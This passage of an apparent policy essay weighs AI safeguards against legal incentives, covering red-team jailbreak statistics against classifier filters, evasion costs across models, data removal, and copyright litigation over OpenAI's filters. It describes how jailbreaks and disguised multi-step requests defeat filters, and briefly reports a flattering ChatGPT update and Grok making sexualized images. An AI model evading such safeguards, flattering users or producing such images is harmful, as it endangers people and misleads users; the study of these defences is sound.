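People who could adapt to the filter did better against it than the prompts did. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a public challenge that February in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but in the last two days of the challenge four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways: software told participants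 whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week.

Sharma and colleagues also took a sample of the red-teamers' prompts and added one safeguard at a time.

| Safeguards on the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

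Refusal training made almost no difference in this sample, which was biased against it. The red-teamers had written their prompts to get past a model that already had refusal training, so the sample probably contained few of the plain requests that such training stops. The output classifier came last, when only 2% of the attacks were left to stop, so the table doesn't show how well it would work alone. Still, most of the measured improvement came with the input classifier, which would not count under a law that rewarded only output filters.

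### A cheaper successor

Some answers look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This made the filter about 50% more expensive to run, and they recovered the cost by checking conversations in two stages. If a cheap first check costs $c_1$ and passes a share $e$ of conversations to a second check that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

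$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In an early two-stage version, the first check used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, for an average of $0.43\,c_2$, where $c_2$ is the compute used by the second check. The final version uses a probe for the first check. The probe is a small calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. It passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to about $0.055\,c_2$, an eighth of the earlier figure.

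Red-teamers tried to break each version. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Version | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
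| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours testing the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The cost savings are much better established than the security gain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but if the attempts were independent, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first-generation system refused only 0.073% of traffic in the new tests, which makes the drop about a third.

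No participant in the red-teaming program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Attacks that get past a filter may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. This large difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

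A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a small company renting a model from a supplier usually doesn't have. Ready-made filters may be much less accurate. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which language models used as moderators caught as few as 43.1% of violations.

### What outside testers found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert at the institute took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one. But the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

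Progress has been much slower outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, contrasted five hours of work to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build their extra classifiers for one kind of danger, and the institute points out that requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block.

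More capable models aren't automatically better protected. Across the models in a public competition, the AI Security Institute found that general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). The Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them, so companies' incentives to invest in safeguards matter.

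AI companies can have reasons other than a legal reward to strengthen safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies did this without a safe harbor to reward them.

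By mid-2026, companies differed widely in how hard their models were to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports running several hundred thousand prompts against four models. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would need to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

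These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks. Like the counts of copied text in ChatGPT conversations, the prices reflect all of a company's safeguards together. But all four developers are American companies that face much the same law, so the law alone can't explain a more than hundredfold difference in price.

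The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, has newer figures. In tests of requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. Attackers can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 44% against Gemini 4 Neon and 13% against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, one success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, and a company that monitors accounts might notice the failed attempts before one succeeds.

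### Limits that a better classifier doesn't remove

A dangerous project can consist of many questions that a chemistry student might also ask. A filter that judges exchanges one at a time can't stop such a project without also blocking the student. A company can look for patterns across an account, but the user can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

Sharma and colleagues are more optimistic because making a weapon takes many steps. In a simplified version of their argument, suppose an attacker gets a usable answer for each step with probability 0.6, roughly what the most successful red-teamer achieved, and needs all $N$ of them. The chance of getting every answer is

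$$0.6^N,$$

which is 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. The calculation assumes that success at one step says nothing about success at the next. That is doubtful if someone has learned how to make questions look harmless, since the same skill would help at every step.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general, theoretical limit. An affordable filter has to use less computing power than the model it protects. In principle, a user could disguise a request so that the model has enough computing power to work out its meaning but the filter does not. The filter then cannot tell the request from a harmless one. The paper also identifies a setting in which filtering the model's answers is too hard for any efficient filter.

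Their proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. They show that some models can't be protected this way, but not that this is true of every commercial model, and they don't estimate how often such attacks would work in practice. They also cover only filters with no access to the model's internal workings, so they don't fully apply to a system that includes a probe.

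Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that judgment has to be part of the model. Their conclusion supports continuing to fund refusal training, even though it performed poorly in Anthropic's comparison. A model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can help with it, and a well-trained model could decline at that point.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

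A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't explain it to someone who gets past the filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested keeping such knowledge out of models. They trained several models from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. Removing the text added less than 1% to the computation used in training, and these models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

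The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so one with a search tool might find and use the information its developer had left out of the training data.

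The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the other biology it has learned. The AI Security Institute says the early evidence on removing training data is encouraging, particularly for open-weight models, but that it is unclear how precisely developers can target the technique in practice.

Hacking skills may be harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained.

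The remaining skill also showed on BB Arena, a small independent benchmark, where Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises in November 2026, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model solved 22. This is weak evidence because a model can score low by refusing exercises as well as by failing them.

Moonshot's result was probably modest because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. A developer can delete hacking guides, but customers want a model that understands code. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness, with coding as their example. Specialized knowledge about pathogens is easier to separate from what most customers need.

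Anthropic's filter, the best classifier, adds about 1% to the computation needed for every answer. O'Brien and colleagues' method of removing data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, a one-time increase. Mistakes in removing data can add more, because a developer that removes too little or too much may have to train the model again.

### What survives a download

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It tests commercial models through the developers' own services, but tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, because a developer's filter isn't included when someone downloads a model. If a company added an excellent filter to its own service, its open-weight results wouldn't improve.

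Refusal training stays in a downloaded model but is often easy to defeat. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. The experiments on Llama showed that users can also remove refusals altogether with cheap further training.

Unlearning is also easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed its effect, far less data than the 300 million tokens used against the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Unlearning is attractive because a developer can try it on a finished model, but so far it has been much less durable than leaving the material out of the training data.

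Filters can still work after a model is fine-tuned. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model while controls outside it stay in place. Many businesses fine-tune a model on the developer's own platform instead of downloading it. If one of them accidentally weakens the model's refusals, the developer's filter can still check the answers.

### Which safeguard works against which threat

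The table brings these results together. Its entries for filters assume a well-built classifier for the danger in question, which many models lack.

| Threat | Classifier filters | Refusal training and unlearning | Removing training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a company's service | Strong, with few false alarms | Stops many plain requests, but some get answers | Helps unless a search tool supplies the missing facts |
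| Determined expert using the service | Can add hours of work, but experts have beaten every system the AI Security Institute tested | Weak alone | Limits what a jailbreak can reveal, but the expert may supply missing facts |
| Someone who downloads an open-weight model | None, because the user can leave them out | Cheap to undo | The most durable, though tested mainly on small models |
| Newly discovered danger | Developer can revise the rules and retrain the classifier | Needs further training of the model | Usually needs a new training run |

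Filters are especially useful against new dangers because a developer can add a category to the written rules, generate new examples and retrain a small model. Removing dangerous material from the training data requires the developer to know what is dangerous months before release. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a danger discovered afterwards stays in every copy.

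Filters and data removal largely compensate for each other's weaknesses. A model trained without dangerous material can still use dangerous facts supplied in a prompt, but a filter may recognize them there. If the filter fails, the attacker gets only what the model knows, which is less when dangerous material was removed from its training data. A company that spends its whole safety budget on one method leaves a weakness that the other could have reduced.

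Combining safeguards helps most when they fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers. The first pair also blocked more attacks, even though the probe used far less compute than a second classifier. Adding a different kind of safeguard may therefore help more than adding another of the same kind.

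How long a filter keeps a dangerous skill out of reach also depends on other developers. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even a perfect filter on the leading closed models would therefore have kept a determined attacker from getting those skills for only a few months, unless open-weight developers had also kept those skills out of training.

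## Where AI companies have put their safety effort

To prove that the law steers safety work towards filters, a researcher would need a company's internal records showing how much money, staff and engineering time went to filters and how much to training, before and after a legal change. The evidence would be convincing if filter work rose and training work fell soon after a ruling such as *Bartz*, with no similar shift at companies that the ruling barely affected.

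No AI company appears to publish such figures. OpenAI (2026) told the court in New York that it had invested "significant time and resources" in preventing regurgitation, but gave no amount. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), the company says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on handing over evidence in the same lawsuit.

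Public promises of resources are hard to check too. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists mainly of the dates when companies introduced safeguards and the changes they made under pressure.

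### OpenAI's safeguards in order

OpenAI's September 2026 brief in the authors' case gives the most complete timeline of one company's measures. The table adds dates from the publishers' motion for sanctions and from *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 or earlier | OpenAI began removing duplicates from training data, for GPT-2 | OpenAI |
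| By spring 2020 | It extended the search to near-copies, for GPT-3 | OpenAI |
| May 2022 | It began the work that led to the output filter | News Plaintiffs |
| Around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | It trained models to refuse requests for copyrighted text | OpenAI |
| May and June 2023 | It ran tests for regurgitation, shortly after a letter from the New York Times | News Plaintiffs |
| September and December 2023 | The Authors Guild sued, then the Times | Hendrix |
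| 2023 and 2024 | OpenAI improved the refusal training | OpenAI |
| After the lawsuits | It took further steps on the filter, which the public version of the motion blacks out | News Plaintiffs |

The filter's start date is missing, but it must be after ChatGPT's launch. Bloomberg Law reported that the 88 million logs OpenAI had to hand over came from before the filter, and most of them are ChatGPT conversations.

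OpenAI was removing duplicates at least four years before the Authors Guild and the Times sued. This rules out the simplest account of how the law steers investment, in which a company faces a lawsuit, adds a filter and otherwise leaves its models alone. The filter doesn't fit that account well either, because work on it apparently began before ChatGPT existed. The law could still have influenced these decisions, since companies can anticipate lawsuits. YouTube, for example, had promised to build a system for identifying music before Viacom sued it.

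Most of the work dated to 2023 or later concerns what users see. OpenAI dates its improvements in refusal training to 2023 and 2024, and the publishers place the tests and the later filter work in the same period. Refusal training does not remove memorized text from the model. OpenAI dates its later work on memorization itself, such as the search for repeated phrases, only to "later models". These dates don't show whether the company kept reducing memorization throughout or concentrated on outputs once it expected to be sued.

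OpenAI's lawyers wrote the brief to argue fair use. Early dates help their case because the brief cites the long history of these measures as a sign that OpenAI always meant its models to write new text. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to remove duplicates. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the companion brief in the news cases, says the same practices apply to news articles but adds no dates.

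The four categories in the September brief also omit some measures, including the blocklist for the publishers' web domains. PayAuthors gives no start date for the blocklist. OpenAI also stopped using books from the pirate site Library Genesis after GPT-3.5. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so that change predates both lawsuits. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, which would reduce the risk of a piracy claim like the one Anthropic settled. It would do less about memorization, since OpenAI concedes that at least some of the authors' books, or parts of them, were on other websites it used.

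### The dispute over Project Giraffe

Staff figures are also missing for Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal effort to find and block regurgitated text. In January 2026 the plaintiffs questioned Vinnie Monaco, an employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf. He called Giraffe "a long-running project with a lot of people working on it", but named only three colleagues and "various folks from our legal team", and said he would have to consult meeting notes to name anyone else. He also couldn't estimate how many times OpenAI had evaluated the filter or say whether it covered Times articles.

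In February the court ordered OpenAI to answer questions about the project, as Moreno reported. Magistrate Judge Wang (2026) then found, in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*, that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness, Monaco, who had spent between two and five hours preparing for three topics and had spoken only to lawyers. OpenAI's counsel had objected more than 200 times. Wang granted the plaintiffs another three and a half hours with Monaco but did not decide whether to punish the company.

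The second deposition took place on April 8. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) describes the transcript as largely redacted in the public documents. The publishers say the deposition proved that OpenAI could search its training data and logs for their articles all along, after telling the court for two years that it could not do so efficiently. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex.

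The lawyers' involvement in Giraffe suggests that legal risk was one motive for the filter, but it is weak evidence of how strong that motive was, because almost any company would consult lawyers about a copyright filter. The phrase "a lot of people" also means little unless we know how many people clean the data and train the models.

Monaco's testimony shows that better evidence exists. He said he couldn't name the other people who wrote the Giraffe code without checking its Git history, a log of each change, its date and its author. A court or an auditor could use such logs to count how many people worked each month on the filter and on the code that prepares training data. The counts would be rough, since one change can take a minute or a month, but far better than anything now public.

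### What changed after public complaints

The order of events is clearer for image and video generators, because the complaints and responses were public. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, and users immediately made clips of famous film and cartoon characters. Rights holders objected, and within days chief executive Sam Altman promised them more control over their characters and Sora began refusing many requests for those characters. In February 2026 Disney and the Motion Picture Association protested about similar clips from Seedance 2.0, a generator made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. Neither company announced that it would retrain its model without the studios' films.

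Midjourney, an image generator, instead contested the lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed against it in June 2025. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Midjourney answered that the studios could have used its notice-and-takedown procedure but had not. That procedure requires neither a filter nor any change to the model. Warner Bros. Discovery, which sued that September, alleged that Midjourney had temporarily blocked users from animating some of its characters and then lifted the block. If that is true, the earlier lawsuit was not enough to make Midjourney keep a filter it already had.

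Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, xAI's chatbot, alter photographs of real people, some of them minors, to show them nearly undressed. Regulators including Britain's Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the service. X first limited image editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced technical measures to stop that account from putting real people into revealing clothes, and said it would block such images in places where they were illegal. X announced no change to how xAI trains the model. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes made sexualized images, even when they said the person in the picture had not consented.

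A company can hardly use training to block content by location, because the same model serves every country. Where laws differ, a company that wants to offer as much as each country allows needs controls outside the model.

These cases are consistent with safe harbors steering investment toward output filters, but they are a biased sample. Outsiders can see when a product starts refusing a request, but not when a company removes images from the next model's training data, so a company that did both would look like one that only added a filter. None of these companies was trying to qualify for a safe harbor. They faced lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, all of which would have eased if the images had stopped for any reason.

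### Training work that earned no protection

Some of the most prominent safety work in training in 2026 brought no legal benefit. In January, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in training. It is separate from the lists of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic's classifiers are based on. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles. The new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

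OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October, when it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. It retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring training methods to teach models why the principles matter. Moonshot also addressed safety in the model itself by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

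The published documents don't show how much either company spends on this work. A few people can write a constitution, and the expensive part is the training that follows, for which neither company gives a figure. Both companies also have commercial reasons to do the work, since customers want a model that behaves sensibly in situations nobody foresaw. It could have some legal value too. The RISE Act would reward developers for publishing a model specification if Congress passed it, and a written account of a model's principles might help a company argue that it took reasonable care. Still, the documents are evidence against the idea that companies fund only what the law rewards, and they address problems that a filter for copied text or weapons recipes doesn't.

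Anthropic's decisions in November suggest another motive for building filters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

When a company holds back a new model until its filter is good enough, a better filter is worth whatever the company would earn by selling the model sooner. For a leading developer, that could easily exceed what it would save through reduced legal liability. The delay also creates a better incentive than a safe harbor that accepts a token filter, because a company that judges its filter honestly gains nothing from a bad one.

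### Other reasons to choose a filter

Filters are often cheap, which might explain their popularity regardless of the law, but Anthropic kept working on its weapons classifiers even when they were expensive to run. Low cost is also a poor reason to choose a filter over de-duplicating training data, which can save money. A company that cared only about cost would do both, and OpenAI did both.

Speed explains the public cases better, because a company can add a filter far sooner than it can retrain a model. If speed is the main reason, companies should also make quick repairs when nobody is threatening to sue. There is some evidence that they do. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. A filter could not easily have caught the flattery, so OpenAI made a quick repair by restoring an earlier version of the model within days. A lasting repair had to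 involve training, and OpenAI said it would revise its training methods.

A company can also instruct its model not to quote at length, which requires neither retraining nor a filter. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic's hidden instructions for Claude's search tool tell it not to quote more than a short sentence from the pages it finds. He guessed that the Times lawsuit might help explain this. Whatever the reason, the instruction costs almost nothing, takes effect immediately and covers new articles that an index of training data would miss.

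Customer demand is a weak explanation for filters against copied text. OpenAI argues that people don't use ChatGPT to reproduce old news articles. If so, few users would notice whether the filter was there, and most of its value to OpenAI must come from elsewhere. Business customers care more, because some vendors cover customers' copyright costs only if the customers leave the filter on, but that demand is a response to copyright law. OpenAI says it has worked with news organizations since 2023, including the Associated Press and Axel Springer. These partners may care about the filter too, since publishers that license their articles would not want ChatGPT to reproduce them for free.

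Customers, the public and a company's own staff all have reasons to want filters on sexual images and help with weapons, whatever the law says. Legal risk therefore explains copyright filters better than it explains filters against dangerous help.

How a company releases its models also affects where it puts its safety effort. Meta relied on training for its open-weight Llama models, while Anthropic could cite a filter. Both were defending themselves under the same law in the same court, so the law's wording can't explain the difference.

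### A study that could separate the explanations

A good test of whether legal risk leads companies to build filters needs a legal change with a known date that affects one kind of filter but not another. *Cox v. Sony* comes close, because the March 2026 ruling made AI companies less likely to be liable for infringement by their users but has nothing to do with weapons. If companies build copyright filters to reduce legal risk, work on them should have slowed after the ruling compared with work on weapons filters at the same company. Work on both should have changed in much the same way if companies build filters because they are cheap and quick to make.

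Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the monthly hours that engineers spend on copyright filters before and after the ruling, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ the hours they spend on weapons filters. The estimated effect is

$$\beta = \frac{C_1 - C_0}{C_0} - \frac{W_1 - W_0}{W_0}.$$

Suppose copyright hours fell from 1,000 to 700, or 30%, and weapons hours from 2,000 to 1,900, or 5%. The estimated effect of *Cox* is then a fall of 25 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both teams equally, such as a hiring freeze, but not what affected only one of them. For example, more capable models may have required more work on weapons filters in the same months, which would make the effect of *Cox* look larger than it was.

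The true effect may also be small, since *Cox* did not affect the much larger claims over training. Lawyers reacted quickly, but it is unknown whether any engineer's work changed. MLex's *OpenAI say newspapers don't have triable US copyright case* (2026) reports that by June OpenAI was using a recent Supreme Court ruling on contributory liability to seek judgment against the newspapers.

*Bartz* should have had the opposite effect from *Cox*, because it made outputs that don't infringe copyright more valuable. If work on copyright filters rose after *Bartz* and fell after *Cox*, the low cost of that work probably couldn't explain both changes. But the effect of *Bartz* is harder to isolate, because *Kadrey* followed two days later and Anthropic's piracy settlement later that year gave companies a separate reason to spend money on lawful copies.

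To find out whether filters displace training, researchers would have to compare the hours spent on training, not its share of safety work. If a company doubles its filter team from 10 people to 20 and keeps 30 on training, the share working on training falls from 75% to 60%, even though the number of people working on it hasn't changed.

The study would also have to run until the companies release their next models, because a change in the training data shows up only then, while a filter can appear within weeks of a ruling. After three months, a company that had put equal new effort into both would seem to have chosen filters. The same delay limits the evidence from the cases of Sora, Seedance and Grok, where the public response came within days or weeks.

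Outsiders without access to internal records could still test the companies' models. Every month, they could send each model the same set of requests and record which ones it answers, which it refuses and which a filter cuts off. They could also measure how much text each new open-weight model has memorized, because they can run it without a filter. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so one unusual year at one of them could determine the result.

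The fair use decision pending in New York gives researchers a chance to measure properly how the law affects companies' safety investment. Hendrix reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6 and will soon consider fair use. Researchers would have to start measuring before he rules. Even then, they might underestimate the effect, because companies that expect a particular outcome may already have begun to adjust.

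## Ways to write the protection so that it rewards less harm

Lawmakers could make legal protection depend on something broader than a filter, or offer no safe harbor at all. Scholars and campaigners have proposed several designs, which differ mainly in who checks the company's work and how easily the company could fool the checker.

### Separate duties for training and filtering

*From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) proposes an "AI harbour", modelled on section 512, that would give companies immunity in exchange for duties that depend on their role. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate their datasets, limit memorization and watermark outputs with a signal that marks them as machine-made. Deployers, the companies that offer a model to users, would filter outputs, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. A new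 AI Division in the US Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards developed with industry.

A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot would have both sets of duties, so it couldn't earn full protection with a filter alone. Lin and Guan call the scheme graduated immunity. One way to graduate it would be to split the liability discount between filtering and training. In the earlier invented example, a company with both measures and a 90% discount pays $12.5 million in total. If a filter alone earned a discount of $a$, the company would pay $2 + 20(1-a)$ million dollars without the training. It would therefore add the training as long as the discount for the filter alone was less than 47.5%.

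A vague duty to curate data would be easy to game. Developers already remove duplicates because it saves training time, so they could claim immunity for work they would have done anyway. The AI Division would have to set a limit on memorization. If it relied on industry to agree on one, it might wait a long time, as happened with standard technical measures under section 512.

The AI harbour also covers only claims over outputs, not claims that training was illegal. Seven months after the article appeared, *Cox v. Sony* made immunity from many output claims less valuable.

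Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* divides the duties differently, under German tort law. Upstream providers, which supply models to other businesses or release them as open source, would generally not have to filter outputs or respond to notices about particular infringements. A business that builds a product on the model knows the product's purpose and can better foresee what will go wrong, so it would have to filter once it knew of an unlawful output. A developer that runs its own public chatbot would have the same duty.

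Only unusually high-risk services would have to look for infringements before receiving a notice. Feng's example is a Chinese case about a platform where users trained and shared add-ons that reliably produced images of Ultraman, a Japanese character. The court held that the platform could be liable even if the rightsholder had not complained.

Exempting upstream providers from filtering makes sense because they can't see every product built on their models. But Feng would not require them to reduce memorization instead, and mentions training methods only as possible ways to stop a known infringement from recurring. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule that applied only to the downstream company could make the product less safe, although Tsoy's model predicts otherwise. Lawmakers could avoid this risk by exempting from filtering only those upstream providers that meet a training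 duty like the one in the AI harbour.

### Asking what else the company could have done

Ben Anderson, writing in New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law*, proposes that courts compare a company's safeguards with the alternatives. They would ask which other measures were feasible when the company released its model, how much infringement those measures would have prevented, and how much less useful they would have made the model. If the company had skipped a measure that would have worked without making the model much less useful, it could be liable for its users' infringement.

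Anderson calls this "RAD-plus", after the "reasonable alternative design" test for defective products. The "plus" refers to a company's conduct, including its red-teaming, its policy on repeat infringers and its willingness to let outsiders study the model. In one version, Congress would give companies that took reasonable precautions some protection from vicarious liability.

The proposal would replace a rule that protects sellers of products with substantial lawful uses. The rule comes from *Sony v. Universal*, the 1984 Supreme Court decision on video recorders. Anderson argues that it favours developers who release a model and have no further contact with its users. Developers who stay in contact can improve safeguards and cut off infringers, but they are more exposed to lawsuits.

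In the invented example, training costs $10 million and prevents another $15 million of harm, so a court should find it unreasonable to skip. A company that did both would owe nothing for the remaining harm and would spend $12 million, while one with only a filter would pay $22 million. However, the people suing would have to discover and prove that the training was missing. If their chance of doing so is $d$, the company with only a filter expects to pay

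$$2 + 20d$$

million, and it will add the training only if $d$ is more than one half. Anderson accepts that secrecy in the industry would make such cases difficult. Courts might therefore end up demanding better filters, which are easier to test.

Another objection is that developers might avoid inventing safeguards that courts would later require. Anderson thinks this objection is stronger in copyright than in ordinary product safety, because customers want safe products but some may prefer a model that can infringe. Anderson also hoped that judges might adopt RAD-plus without an act of Congress, but the intent requirement in *Cox* makes that unlikely.

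The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model bill for state legislators to adopt. The bill treats leading AI models as products and lists filters, testing, monitoring and security among the factors for judging whether a model is defective. Filters and other guardrails would have to be reasonably robust against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning that removes safety training. Compliance with a regulation or industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These record-keeping rules would partly solve Anderson's secrecy problem.

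### Protecting companies for results

A legislature could instead protect a company only if independent tests showed that little harm was getting through. Suppose the 90% discount in the invented example applied only if residual harm was at most $6 million. The table shows the company's total cost if it would otherwise pay for all the harm it causes, and if it would pay for only 10%.

| Choice | Residual harm ($m) | Protected? | Cost if it pays for all harm ($m) | Cost if it pays for 10% ($m) |
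|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | No | 100 | 10 |
| Filter alone | 20 | No | 22 | 4 |
| Training alone | 25 | No | 35 | 12.5 |
| Both | 5 | Yes | 12.5 | 12.05 |

A company that would pay for all harm chooses both measures, so residual harm stays at $5 million instead of rising to $20 million as it did when any good filter earned the discount. But this company would have chosen both without a safe harbor too, at a cost of $17 million, so the safe harbor only saves it $4.5 million at the expense of the people it harms. A company that would pay for only 10% of the harm ignores the offer and buys the filter alone.

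The offer changes what a company does only between these extremes. If the company expects to pay a share $b$ of the harm, it chooses both when

$$12 + 0.5b < 2 + 20b,$$

which means when $b$ is above 51%. Without a safe harbor, it would do so only above 67%. Even complete immunity would lower the cut-off only to 50%. A better condition therefore works only if companies already expect to pay for much of the harm they cause.

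Choosing the test is harder than choosing the limit. For copied text, a regulator could count cases in a random sample of real conversations. If a sample of $n$ conversations contains no cases, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a company would need about three million conversations without a case to show a rate below one in a million. For weapons, testers would need a substitute measure, such as the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak, and a company could improve its score on that measure without making a disaster less likely. The test would also need a limit on refusals of harmless requests, like the one in China's standard, or a company could pass by blocking almost everything.

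Companies will also tune their systems to the test. If a company could spend $1 million to make its filter pass without reducing the $20 million in real harm, its total cost would be only $5 million, and it would drop the training. But the test doesn't have to be perfect. If a model with only a filter passes by luck with probability $q$, the company's expected cost is $22 - 18q$ million, so training is still cheaper as long as the test fails such a model at least 47% of the time.

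Hidden questions that change from test to test would make tuning harder, but they would also make it harder for a company to predict whether it qualifies, and that predictability is much of a safe harbor's appeal. A regulator could publish the limit and the kinds of harm it measures while keeping the exact questions secret.

Protection based on a test should also expire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its model or software and users change their behaviour. They recommend that auditors state the conditions a finding depends on, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

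### Who could check the training

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ greatly in how much an auditor learns about training. The cost estimates are very uncertain. The last column gives their expectations in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees of the training | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about it | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
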